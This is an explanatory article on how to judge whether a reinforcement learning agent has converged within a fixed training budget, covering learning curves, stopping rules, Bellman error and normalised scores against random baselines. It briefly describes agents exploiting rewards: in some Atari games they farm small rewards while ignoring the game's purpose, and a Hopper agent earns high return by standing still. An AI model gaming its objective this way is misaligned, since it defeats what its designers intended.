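# Judging Whether a Reinforcement Learning Agent Has Converged Within a Fixed Training Budget

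## Training runs, budgets and learning curves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator such as a video game or a model of a robot, and receives a numerical reward that depends on its actions. Training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Atari games and chess at a superhuman level, and AI companies use it to further train language models that have already learned to predict text.

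A training run seldom has a natural end, so researchers usually decide beforehand how much training the agent will get. This amount is the training budget, and the run stops when the agent has used it up. If the agent's score has nearly stopped rising by then, it may have reached the level that the learning method reaches on this task, or it may still rise or fall with more training. Whoever reports the result has to say which, and saying that the agent "converged" is a common way to claim the first.

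### A training run in a maze

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a small maze to show how a run works. The agent starts from a fixed place and has to find a goal. It observes its position, which is the state of this environment, and chooses a direction. The environment moves it a fixed distance that way, with some noise, or leaves it in place if there is a wall. One action and the environment's response make one environment step. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 on every other step. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent returns to the start for the next one.

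The return is the total reward from one episode. In this maze a plain total would be 1 whether the agent took 15 steps or 1,000, so the experimenters discount it: every step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.99. With rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The shortest route takes 15 steps and earns a return of about 0.86. An agent that takes 200 steps to reach the goal earns about 0.13.

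A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value function as the sum of rewards an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy, and the agent's aim as finding the policy that maximizes this sum. In the maze, values fall from close to 1 next to the goal to at most about 0.86 at the start. The agent estimates these values from experience and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but one time in five it acts at random to explore.

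Patterson and colleagues trained the agent for 30,000 steps and plotted its learning curve, which shows return against the number of steps. In one run the curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent reached the goal early by chance. The next episode lasted so long that its return was practically zero, and the curve stays flat near zero throughout it. By the end of training the agent reliably reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for returns between 0.84 and 0.86. The curve is therefore flat both before the agent has learned much and at the end, when it has little left to learn.

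Every run is partly random because of noise in the environment, the agent's random actions and, if the agent is a neural network, its random starting weights. The seed is the number that fixes this randomness, so training with several seeds gives several independent runs of the same method. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 Deep Q-Network (DQN) agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must climb out of a valley. DQN is a method that estimates values with a neural network. After 100,000 steps, the most common return was about −450, but some agents had returns near −250. The mean, about −425, was typical of neither group. A final score from one seed may therefore reflect luck as much as the method or the budget.

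### Which score, and of which policy

The training score comes from the episodes in which the agent learns, so it includes the effect of exploratory actions. For an evaluation score, researchers run the current policy for several separate episodes without learning and average the returns. Patterson and colleagues call these online and offline returns, and warn that the two kinds of learning curve can look alike although they measure different things. Online returns measure how much reward the agent collects while it learns, and offline returns measure how well its policy would do if learning stopped at that point.

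Whether an agent appears to have stopped learning can depend on whether we look at its training scores or its evaluation scores. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that an agent could explore throughout training, perform poorly, and switch to its best behaviour only for the evaluation. Its training curve could then stay flat while its evaluation scores rose. They still prefer training scores, averaged over the last 100 episodes before each of several points in the run, because they want agents that perform well while they learn. They also note that on Atari games, policies with a small share of random actions tend to do better than policies with none, so switching exploration off does not always raise the score.

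There is also a choice of policy. During a run the software can save copies of the agent, known as checkpoints, and the last copy need not be the best. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters for Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used method, on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. To approximate the true return of every policy along the way, they ran each one from 500 starting states. They then compared three ways of choosing the policy to report:

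- the last policy of the run
- the policy with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes
- the policy with the best average over 5 separate validation episodes, at an extra cost of about 20% of the training steps.

Selecting a policy by validation gave a better result than either taking the last policy or using averages over training episodes in roughly 66% of comparisons. Its advantage grew with how far the agent's performance had fallen from its peak. Validation beat the last policy in 66% of the comparisons that had a winner when the drop was small, and in all of them when it was large. Using averages over training episodes was little better than taking the last policy, partly because 50 recent episodes mix the results of several successive policies.

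These results come from a single learning method, and the typical loss was modest. On a scale from 0 for the run's worst return to 1 for its best, the chosen policy's median score was at least 0.75 in 61 of the 63 combinations of task, training phase and selection rule. Still, a final score can be measured during a temporary drop in performance. Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a later decline. Machado and colleagues show a method that reaches a high score on the game Centipede early in training and then loses it. The highest of many noisy scores is also biased upwards, so the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh evaluation.

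### Why budgets are fixed, and why in steps

The most obvious reason to fix a training budget is limited computing power. The standard test on Atari games runs for 200 million screen frames, which Machado and colleagues estimate is about 38 days of real-time play, and a full benchmark repeats this for about 60 games and several seeds. A common limit also gives every method the same amount of experience and lets researchers estimate in advance how long their experiments will take.

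The last two advantages depend on whether training is measured in steps or episodes. Patterson and colleagues compare two hypothetical agents. In the first episode, one takes 9,999 steps to explore thoroughly and build a model of the environment, while the other finds the goal after 100 steps. The thorough agent may already have a near-optimal policy in the second episode, so a plot of return against episodes would make it look like a much faster learner, even though it has had about a hundred times as much experience. The difference might be small if return were plotted against steps.

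In the maze, a budget of episodes favours slow agents, because their longer episodes give them more practice. The effect is reversed in many Atari games, where good players survive longer. Machado and colleagues observe that an agent that learns a decent policy early will collect more training data than its rivals, which may widen the gap between them. The direction of the distortion depends on whether success shortens or lengthens an episode. A budget of episodes can also make maze runs very long, because a poor agent can take a long time to complete its episodes.

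When the budget is set in steps, the number of episodes depends on how long each one lasts. In the maze, 30,000 steps allow 2,000 episodes of 15 steps each, but only 100 episodes of 300 steps each. The limit may fall in the middle of an episode. Machado and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish it, which usually adds a negligible number of frames.

Giving agents equal experience makes a comparison fair at the chosen training length, but that length may not be sensible. According to Patterson and colleagues, a small number of steps tests early learning, a larger number tests whether the agent can get near the optimum in reasonable time, and a very large number tests whether it can stay there. They advise choosing the number to suit the question. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, suspects that in practice researchers usually choose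 it based on computing costs and somewhat arbitrarily.

### Three lengths, and the Atari units

Training length is how much training an agent has had. Some authors call it a horizon. Echevarrieta and colleagues, for example, use the term "learning horizon" and call it excessively long when a run goes on well after the returns have settled. Training length is unrelated to the length of an episode, which in the maze can be 15 steps or several thousand.

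Experimenters often cap the length of an episode so that a stuck agent can start again, and the cap can change the score. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm on Mountain Car with caps of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter caps made its average performance look better and its runs look more alike, because they cut off the worst episodes.

The discounting horizon is a property of the agent's objective that indicates how far ahead rewards still count. The usual measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), as in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69. The maze agent trains for 30,000 steps, completes episodes in 15 steps once it has learned the route, and has an effective horizon of 100 steps. Raising γ would give distant rewards more weight without extending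 the agent's training.

Castro notes that Atari agents generally learn to maximise discounted rewards, while researchers report undiscounted totals. Either quantity can level off while the other is still changing.

Atari results need one more conversion, since some papers count screen frames and others count steps. The simulator usually repeats each action for four frames, so one step spans four frames. The standard budget of 200 million frames is therefore 50 million steps, or 38 days of play (Castro's paper mistakenly says 38 hours). The budget of 100,000 steps, which researchers use to test how well agents learn from little data, is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. That is 1/500 of the standard budget. Some early work repeated each action for five frames, which changes the conversion.

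### Four meanings of "it converged"

Sometimes a claim of convergence means only that the score is stable, with the learning curve moving by less than some tolerance over some stretch of training. This is the easiest claim to check, but it means little until the researcher specifies the score, the stretch and the tolerance. Stability can also be hard to reach. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, notes that performance in reinforcement learning can oscillate as the agent explores and its policy changes, leaving no steady signal of convergence.

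A stronger claim is that the policy is stable, meaning that further training no longer changes which actions the agent picks. If the policy is stable and the environment stays the same, the expected score is stable too. But the score can be stable while the policy keeps changing. In a maze with two routes of equal length, for example, an agent could switch between them indefinitely without changing the learning curve. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that in a typical set-up such as DQN on Atari, a handful of learning updates changes the top-ranked action in a large fraction of states. A flat learning curve on Atari is therefore poor evidence that the policy is stable.

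Convergence may also mean that the policy is near-optimal. This can be checked in the maze, where the best possible return is known to be about 0.86. For most tasks nobody knows the best possible return, and a stable score doesn't show that the policy is near-optimal. Patterson and colleagues saw some DQN agents in Cliff World get stuck in a corner in every episode and never learn to find the goal. The optimum also depends on the reward and the discount factor. Machado and colleagues observe that in some Atari games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would regard as the point of the game.

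The remaining claim, that more training would not help, is a prediction about steps the agent has not taken. An agent permanently stuck in a corner would satisfy it despite being far from optimal. Echevarrieta and colleagues could apply a version of this claim only by extending their runs to one and a half times the budget. Their convergence phase begins at the first policy whose return lies within one standard deviation of the best return still to come, provided that another such policy follows soon after. The rule also assigns at least the last tenth of every extended run to this phase, even if no policy qualifies, so it can divide a run into phases but cannot establish that a particular run had finished learning. Formal definitions of convergence are more exact, but a researcher who has only the budgeted run still lacks the later returns and must either predict them or train for longer.

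## What theory says about convergence and when to stop

The strongest guarantees apply when we know every reward and the probability of every outcome. We can then calculate a policy and prove that it is close enough to optimal to stop. The guarantees are weaker when the agent has to learn from experience, and weaker still when it stores its values in a neural network.

### Stopping value iteration

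Value iteration calculates the value function from a known model of the environment. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, often zero, and sweeps through all the states repeatedly. Each sweep gives state s a new value:

V_new(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × expected V_old(next state)]

The greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, give a bound on how much this policy can lose. If every state's value changed by less than d in the last sweep, the greedy policy is within 2dγ/(1 − γ) of optimal in every state. To get within ε of optimal, we can therefore stop when

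d < ε(1 − γ)/(2γ)

The rule works because each sweep discounts the old values by γ. If the last change was at most d, the next is at most γd, the one after that at most γ²d, and so on. All future changes add up to at most γd/(1 − γ), so the current values are within that distance of the optimal ones. By a similar argument, the true value of the greedy policy is within γd/(1 − γ) of the current values. Adding the two distances gives the factor of 2.

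For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.0005, roughly 200 times smaller than the acceptable error. An example with a single state shows why it has to be so small. The state gives a reward of 1 on every step, so its true value is 100. Starting from zero, value iteration adds 1, then 0.99, then about 0.98. When the change per sweep has fallen to 0.01, the estimate is still about 1 too low. After about 760 sweeps, the change reaches the threshold and the estimate is about 0.05 too low.

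Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note that the greedy policy becomes optimal after a finite number of sweeps, and in practice often does so long before the values settle. It is safe to stop once the test is met, but it may have been safe well before then.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bound is useless. In the one-state example, the value would grow by 1 in every sweep and never converge. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) describes a classical test for this case. It checks whether all states' values change by nearly the same amount in a sweep, so the one-state example passes immediately. If the largest and smallest changes differ by at most ε, the greedy policy's average reward per step is within ε of the best possible.

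A stopping test is useful only if the calculation eventually passes it. With discounting, bounded rewards and a finite number of states, it always does. Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026), in *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, point out that stopping is less obvious for general control systems, and that authors often skip the proof. The values may converge in each state, but at such different speeds that the largest change across all states never becomes small. Granzotto and colleagues prove that the calculation stops for a class of deterministic systems, and derive error bounds that stay finite when γ is 1. They assume that every sweep is computed exactly.

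### Q-learning's guarantee in the limit

An agent without a model has to estimate values from experience. In its basic form, Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × max over b of Q(s′, b)]

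The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and three conditions hold for every state and action:

- the agent tries the action in that state infinitely often
- the step sizes for that entry add up to infinity
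- the squares of those step sizes add up to a finite number.

The second condition lets the agent correct any starting error, however large, and the third makes the noise average out. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both, but a constant step size of 0.1 fails the third. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring infinitely many tries may seem strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with fewer.

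These conditions concern an infinite run, so no finite run can confirm them, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the table takes to become accurate. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, each of which ends the episode. The first always pays 0.05. The second pays 1,000 once in 10,000 tries on average and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice, with a mean reward of 0.1. If the second action's table entry starts at zero, there is a 90% chance that it is still zero after 1,000 tries. In that case, the values and the policy would look settled even though the policy was wrong. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will eventually correct this.

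The test for value iteration doesn't help here. With a step size of 1/1,000, an update moves an entry by only a thousandth of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence, so the changes may be small even if the values are inaccurate.

### Stopping rules that hold with a chosen probability

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the stopping rules used in practice were ad hoc and could end training too early or much too late. They proposed rules that fail only with a probability δ chosen in advance.

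The simplest case is a choice among n actions that each give a random reward of 0 or 1, with no states. The agent tries each action (4/ε²) ln(2n/δ) times and picks the one with the highest average. The chosen action's mean reward is then within ε of the best with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 10 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 2,400 tries per action, or 24,000 in total. Action elimination can reduce the number of tries by dropping each action as soon as it is clearly worse than another.

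With several states, the agent keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every Q-value. The gap between them depends on how far an average of random rewards is likely to be from the true mean, and it shrinks as the agent gathers data. The agent drops an action when its upper estimate falls below the lower estimate for another action in the same state. It stops when the gap is smaller than ε(1 − γ)/2 for every remaining action in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the greedy policy for the lower estimates is then within ε of optimal.

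The proof assumes a finite table and rewards with a known bound. It also applies only if the algorithm stops, which can take an enormous amount of data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, values can be as high as 100. For an allowed error of ε = 0.1, the gap has to fall below 0.0005. In the version that learns a model of the environment, the gap after m tries is more than 200/√m, so the agent needs over 160 billion tries of each remaining action in each state. With an allowed error of 10, it still needs over 16 million.

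Even-Dar and colleagues also analysed an easier setting, in which the agent can sample any state and action at will. Their worst-case upper bound on the number of samples is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, and contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion for γ = 0.99. Typical problems may need far fewer samples. In their experiments on random environments with 20 states and 50 actions, action elimination needed 40% to 50% fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning to reach the same accuracy. But these runs used up to 20 million samples for a table of 1,000 entries, compared with the standard Atari budget of 50 million steps.

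An Atari agent may never see exactly the same screen twice, so it cannot collect thousands of tries for each one. A neural network gets around this by generalising from one screen to similar ones, but a guarantee would then need assumptions about how well it generalises. Even-Dar and colleagues left this extension to future work. *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018) applies action elimination to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, using an extra signal that indicates whether the agent can rule out the action it has just taken. A linear model makes it possible to prove that the agent probably discards only actions it doesn't need. This guarantee doesn't establish when a researcher should end training.

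### Neural networks and the Bellman error

Watkins and Dayan's theorem covers only tables, and they warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. Unlike an update to a single table entry, an update to a network changes weights that many states share, so correcting the estimate for one state can make others worse. The agent uses those estimates as targets for later updates, so the values may diverge. They may also oscillate, because new values change the policy, which changes the data the agent collects, which changes the values again. No general theorem rules out divergence or oscillation for the networks and methods in common use.

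Without such a theorem, researchers might look for a measurable sign that the values are accurate. One candidate is the Bellman error, which compares an estimate with the reward and the estimate that follow it. For a fixed policy, it is

Q(s, a) − expected [r + γQ(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the policy's next action. If this is zero for every state and action, the values are exact. The change in a sweep of value iteration measures much the same thing, so it may seem natural to stop when the Bellman error is small.

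*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows why a low Bellman error can be misleading. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every value estimate is 100 too high. The discounted estimate for the next step is then 99 too high, so most of the error cancels out and the Bellman error is 1. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the expected size of the Bellman error is also 1, although the value errors are 100 times smaller. With this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 can accompany an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. The test for value iteration accounts for this by using a very low threshold and covering every state.

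A finite dataset cannot cover every state, so the Bellman error measured on it can be zero even when the values are badly wrong. Suppose one state always leads to a second and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. If the data contain only the transition between them, a network could assign 99 to the first state and 100 to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the measured Bellman error would be 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0.

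Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem on five simulated robot tasks. They trained networks to estimate the values of an expert policy, using data from either the expert or noisier versions of it. Bellman residual minimization reduces the Bellman error directly, while fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly fits the network to targets from an earlier copy of itself. The results below are for the Humanoid task, with value error shown as a fraction of the average true value. In the noisy data, half of the actions were random and the rest had noise added.

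| Method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bellman residual minimization | Expert | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Bellman residual minimization | Noisy | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Expert | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Noisy | 483.69 | 0.10 |

The network with the lowest Bellman error had by far the least accurate values. But Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated when Fujimoto and colleagues compared networks trained by the same method and tested them on data from the policy itself. Under those conditions, a falling Bellman error may indicate that the values are improving, but it doesn't provide a threshold for stopping.

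These experiments only concern value estimates for a fixed policy. Even perfect estimates would not show that an agent had finished improving its policy, because an agent stuck in a corner can predict its own poor return exactly.

### Giving up when bad rewards catch up with good ones

Researchers may also stop a run because the agent seems to be failing. Kuang and Leung (2019), in *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simple rule that stops a run as soon as the agent has received at least as many negative rewards as positive ones. They calculated how often this rule ends a run that would have had more positive rewards than negative ones overall.

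In their model, a full run contains x negative rewards and k times as many positive ones, with k greater than 1. All rewards count equally and arrive in random order. The probability of stopping by mistake is 2/(k + 1). For example, two positive rewards and one negative can arrive in three equally likely orders. The rule stops the run after the first reward if the negative one comes first, and after the second if it comes second. The run finishes only if the negative reward comes last, so the probability of error is 2/3.

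The general proof treats the run as a random walk that starts at zero and moves up one for each positive reward and down one for each negative reward. The rule stops the run if the walk returns to zero or goes below it. A walk starts with a downward step with probability 1/(k + 1), and must later return to zero because it ends above zero. If a walk starts upwards but returns to zero, flipping every step up to its first return gives a walk that starts downwards and ends in the same place. This one-to-one pairing, known as the reflection principle, shows that the two groups are equally likely, so the rule stops the run with probability 2/(k + 1).

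With k positive rewards for every negative one, the error is 2/(k + 1), which is 33% when k is 5 and still 20% when k is 9. Simulations agreed closely with this formula. Kuang and Leung also considered ignoring a negative reward if it comes first, but with 80 positive and 20 negative rewards this lowered the calculated error only from 40% to about 38%. They conclude that premature stopping can never be ruled out, because the error is above zero for any finite k.

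That conclusion holds for this rule in this model, where the numbers of good and bad rewards are fixed from the start and the agent doesn't learn. A real agent usually performs worst at the beginning, so its negative rewards would tend to come early and the rule would probably make more mistakes than the formula predicts. The percentages therefore don't apply to practical plateau tests, although these can also stop a run too early.

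### Agents with limited internal state

The results so far describe convergence in terms of the environment's states, which the agent often cannot observe fully. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) instead defines convergence in terms of the agent's internal state, which includes everything the agent stores, such as its weights, memory and step size. A bounded agent, like any program on a real computer, has only finitely many possible internal states.

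Their first definition concerns behaviour. At each point in time, it counts the fewest internal states an agent would need to reproduce all of the original agent's future behaviour in that environment. This number can never rise, and the agent's behaviour has converged when it can no longer fall. For example, an agent that pulls lever A once, lever B once and then lever A forever needs three internal states at the start to track which stage it is in. It needs two after the first pull and one after the second, at which point its behaviour has converged. An agent that alternates between the levers forever always needs two states, so its behaviour has converged from the start even though its actions never stop changing. The same applies to an agent that picks levers at random forever, which needs only one state.

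The second definition concerns performance, which can be any measure of expected future reward. It compares the agent's performance at different times when the agent is in the same internal state. The distortion is the largest possible difference from a given time onwards. If it is zero, performance changes only when the internal state does. Abel and colleagues describe an agent with one internal state that always takes the same action, in an environment that gives a reward of 0 for each of the first ten steps and 1 afterwards. If performance means the next reward, the distortion is 1 at first and drops to zero after the tenth step, although the agent's behaviour had converged from the start. By contrast, if neither lever ever gives a reward, the performance of the agent with two levers is constant from the start, but its behaviour converges only after two pulls.

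A finite run cannot establish either kind of convergence in general, because both definitions cover every possible future and a run shows only one history up to the point where it stops. We can work out the answers for the agents above because we know their rules and environments completely. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings of the weights alone, so it is unlikely to return to exactly the same internal state during training, and there may be no two visits to compare. Abel and colleagues leave efficient ways of estimating either quantity to future work. They also leave open whether a bounded version of Q-learning can achieve the convergence that Watkins and Dayan proved, since an agent with finitely many internal states cannot keep shrinking its step size forever.

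## Random policies as a reference point

In the maze, the learning curve was flat near the start of training and again at the end. We can tell such cases apart by comparing the agent with a random policy, which picks actions at random and never learns. If the curve is flat at the random policy's score, the agent has probably learned little that affects its return. If it is flat well above that score, the agent learned something before it stopped improving.

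*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes a task that shows why an agent may never start learning. The agent passes through a row of n states, each with one right and one wrong action. A wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and only a complete sequence of right actions earns a reward of 1. A random policy succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 states. An agent that begins by acting at random will need about 65,000 episodes on average to see its first reward, and its learning curve will stay at zero until then.

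An agent that scores no better than random early in training can still improve later. Schaul and colleagues observed that on the Atari games Battlezone, Zaxxon and Frostbite, performance took a while to start improving. The delay was shorter when the agent learned more often from experiences that it had predicted badly. An agent still at the random level when the budget runs out has made little visible progress, but it might have improved with more training.

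The random policy's score is only a rough floor, because an agent can do worse than random. On the game Gravitar, Schaul and colleagues list scores of 200.5 for the best policy from a run of Double DQN (a refinement of DQN), 245.5 for the random policy and 3,116 for a human. An untrained agent can also differ from a random policy. If its network ranks the same action highest in most states, the agent will keep repeating that action, so it helps to record the agent's own score before training as well. For language models, the usual baseline is the model before reinforcement learning. In safety benchmarks, a random policy has a cost as well as a return.

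The random policy and the agent need the same test conditions. On the game H.E.R.O., the random policy scores 712 in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) but 1,580 in Schaul and colleagues' table. The 2012 tests began at the start of the game and lasted at most 5 minutes, while the later ones began from positions that human players had reached and lasted up to 30 minutes. How often the policy picks a new action may also matter. Bellemare and colleagues describe a random agent that picked one on every frame, while their learning agents picked one every five frames.

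### The normalised score

Returns from different tasks have different scales, so researchers often convert them to a normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

On a normalised scale, the random policy scores 0 and the reference scores 1. For Atari games the reference is usually a human player, which gives a human-normalised score. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human-normalised scores for 40 Atari games and expert-normalised scores for six simulated robot tasks, where the expert is an agent trained with TD3, an established method. The reference can also be a scripted solver, as in the Agentick benchmark's oracle-normalised score.

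One of the robot tasks is Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. Published references for version 4 of this task are 18.8 for the random policy and 3,226 for the expert. An agent with a return of 1,000 then has a normalised score of

(1,000 − 18.8) / (3,226 − 18.8) ≈ 0.31

A Hopper agent can earn about 1,000 by standing still. The reward is 1 for each step on which the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and the penalty cannot exceed 3 in total, so a robot that stands still for the full episode earns between 997 and 1,000. An agent whose learning curve levels off there scores far above the random policy but hasn't learned to hop.

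An agent can earn a return of 1,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps, or by collecting reward as fast as the expert, at about 3.2 per step, and falling after 310 steps. The episode length therefore distinguishes the two. They may also respond differently to further training, since the standing agent has yet to discover hopping and the other has to learn to keep its balance for longer.

Normalisation only shifts and rescales a learning curve, so it doesn't change whether the curve is rising or flat. But it makes the same tolerance easier to use across tasks. On Hopper, for instance, a change of 0.01 in the normalised score is a change of 32 in the return.

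A score of 1 can be far below the best possible. On the game Boxing, the human reference in Schaul and colleagues' table is 9.6 and Double DQN scored 73.5, for a normalised score of 6.8. Most of its improvement over the random policy came after it had passed human level. An expert reference has a similar limitation, because the expert also comes from a training run that stopped at some point. Zhang and colleagues' method averaged 0.93 on the robot tasks, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This puts it close to TD3's level, but doesn't establish whether either had finished learning.

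### Where the normalisation breaks down

Bellemare and colleagues tried a simpler version that divides an agent's score by the absolute value of the random policy's score. It works badly when the random policy scores close to zero. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the random policy almost never gets across, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, the random policy scored 1,526.7 and the best learning agent only 907.3, so no learning agent had a normalised score above 0.6.

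Subtracting the random score and dividing by the gap between the human and random scores solves the scale problem for Freeway. With the references in Schaul and colleagues' table, 0.1 for random and 25.6 for the human, DQN's score of 25.8 becomes 1.01. Asteroids poses a different problem. An agent that scores below the random policy gets a negative normalised score, which correctly shows that it did worse than random, but it may still have learned something, such as a habit that loses points.

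The standard formula fails when the random policy beats the reference. In Schaul and colleagues' data, this happens only for Video Pinball, where the random policy scores higher than the human. Suppose the random policy scores 200 and the human 150. An agent that scores 250 is better than both, but its normalised score is 50/(−50) = −1. Schaul and colleagues avoid this by using the absolute value of the denominator, which changes the score to +1. Better agents then always get higher scores, but the human gets −1, so a score of 1 no longer means human level.

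Video Pinball also distorts averages, because agents score far above both references. One version of Schaul and colleagues' method has a normalised score of 7,367% on this game. Over all 57 games, its mean is 551% and its median is 128%. Without Video Pinball, the mean would be about 429%. Schaul and colleagues warn that the mean is unreliable for this reason. An average learning curve over many games could keep rising because of a single game, even if the agents had stopped improving on most of the others.

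A related problem arises if both the agent and the reference score below the random policy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, encountered it when they used an agent trained with an older method as the reference on 62 Atari games. Suppose the random policy scores 100 and the reference 50. The two negative differences cancel out, which reverses the order of the agents:

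| Agent's score | Standard formula | Zhao and colleagues' version | With absolute value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.63 | −1.6 |
| 50 (same as reference) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 50 | −0.02 |

Zhao and colleagues invert the fraction when both differences are negative, which restores the order in these cases. But the score then grows without limit as the agent approaches the random policy from below, so a tiny improvement can look enormous. Their version also gives a negative score to an agent that beats the random policy when the reference doesn't. They acknowledge this but say it never came up in their Atari results. Using the absolute value keeps the order right in every case, but gives a score of −1 to a reference that does worse than the random policy.

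Even when the formula works as intended, the result depends heavily on the human reference. In the game Seaquest, Bellemare and colleagues' random policy scored 108 points, their best learning agent scored 665, and a beginner who had never played Atari games averaged 156. The human reference in Schaul and colleagues' table is 40,426. The agent's normalised score would be 11.6 with the beginner as the reference, which is far beyond human level, but 0.014 with the other human, which is hardly better than random. The different time limits may account for some of this gap.

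### Testing whether an agent beats random

A small difference from the random policy may be due to chance. Suppose a random policy reaches the goal in 10% of episodes, and a trained agent reaches it in 5 out of 25. The agent seems to be twice as good. But the number of successes for a random policy follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least k successes in 25 episodes is

P(at least k) = sum over i from k to 25 of C(25, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9²⁵⁻ⁱ

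where C(25, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of 25. For k = 5 this is 9.8%, so a policy that had learned nothing would do at least this well about one time in ten. For 6 successes the probability is 3.3%, and for 7 it is just under 1%. With the conventional threshold of 5%, the agent needs at least 6 successes.

This calculation assumes that we know the random policy's success rate. If we also ran the random policy for only 25 episodes and it succeeded in 2 of them, its true rate is uncertain. Fisher's exact test accounts for this by computing the probability that a random split of all the successes between the two groups would favour the agent at least as much as the observed split. For an agent with 6 successes, which makes 8 in total, this probability is about 12%, so the agent no longer passes. Random policies need no training, so running them for thousands of episodes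 usually takes little compute and removes most of this uncertainty.

Failing the test is weak evidence that the agent has learned nothing. If its true success rate is 20%, twice that of the random policy, it has only a 38% chance of getting 6 or more successes in 25 episodes. With 100 episodes, the threshold rises to 16 successes, and the agent has an 87% chance of reaching it. It is therefore worth running more episodes before concluding that a flat curve is at the random level.

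Repeated testing makes an agent that is no better than random more likely to appear to have learned. A researcher who evaluates ten checkpoints of such an agent, with 25 fresh episodes each, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one with 5 or more successes. With a threshold of 6, the chance is 29%. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the checkpoint in advance or by evaluating the selected checkpoint again on new episodes.

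For scores other than success or failure, a common choice is Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. Bellemare and colleagues used it to compare their learning methods, with 30 training runs per method and game. Comparing that many runs with the random policy would test the method, while many episodes from a single run test only the policy that run produced. Bellemare and colleagues caution that such tests tend to magnify small but significant differences. With enough episodes, an agent that succeeds 11% of the time will reliably score significantly better than a random policy that succeeds 10% of the time, although it has hardly learned anything useful.

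### Stronger baselines

Choosing actions at random is often a poor way to play, since many of the actions cancel each other out. Bellemare and colleagues therefore added two other baselines that don't learn. One repeats a fixed action for the whole episode, and the other chooses a fixed action 95% of the time and acts at random otherwise. For each game, they reported the best result over all choices of the fixed action. They compared these baselines with five learning agents trained for 5,000 episodes on each of 55 games.

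A learning agent had the best score in 40 games. The random policy won in only 2 of the other 15, while a constant action won in 9 and a mostly constant one in 4. In all 13 of those games, the best learning agent beat the random policy but lost to a policy that did little more than repeat one action. Some of the results were:

| Game | Random policy | Best constant action | Best learning agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
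| Freeway | 0.0 | 21.0 | 19.1 |
| Centipede | 2,805.1 | 16,527.0 | 8,803.8 |
| Road Runner | 36.2 | 900.0 | 67.7 |
| Tennis | −24.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

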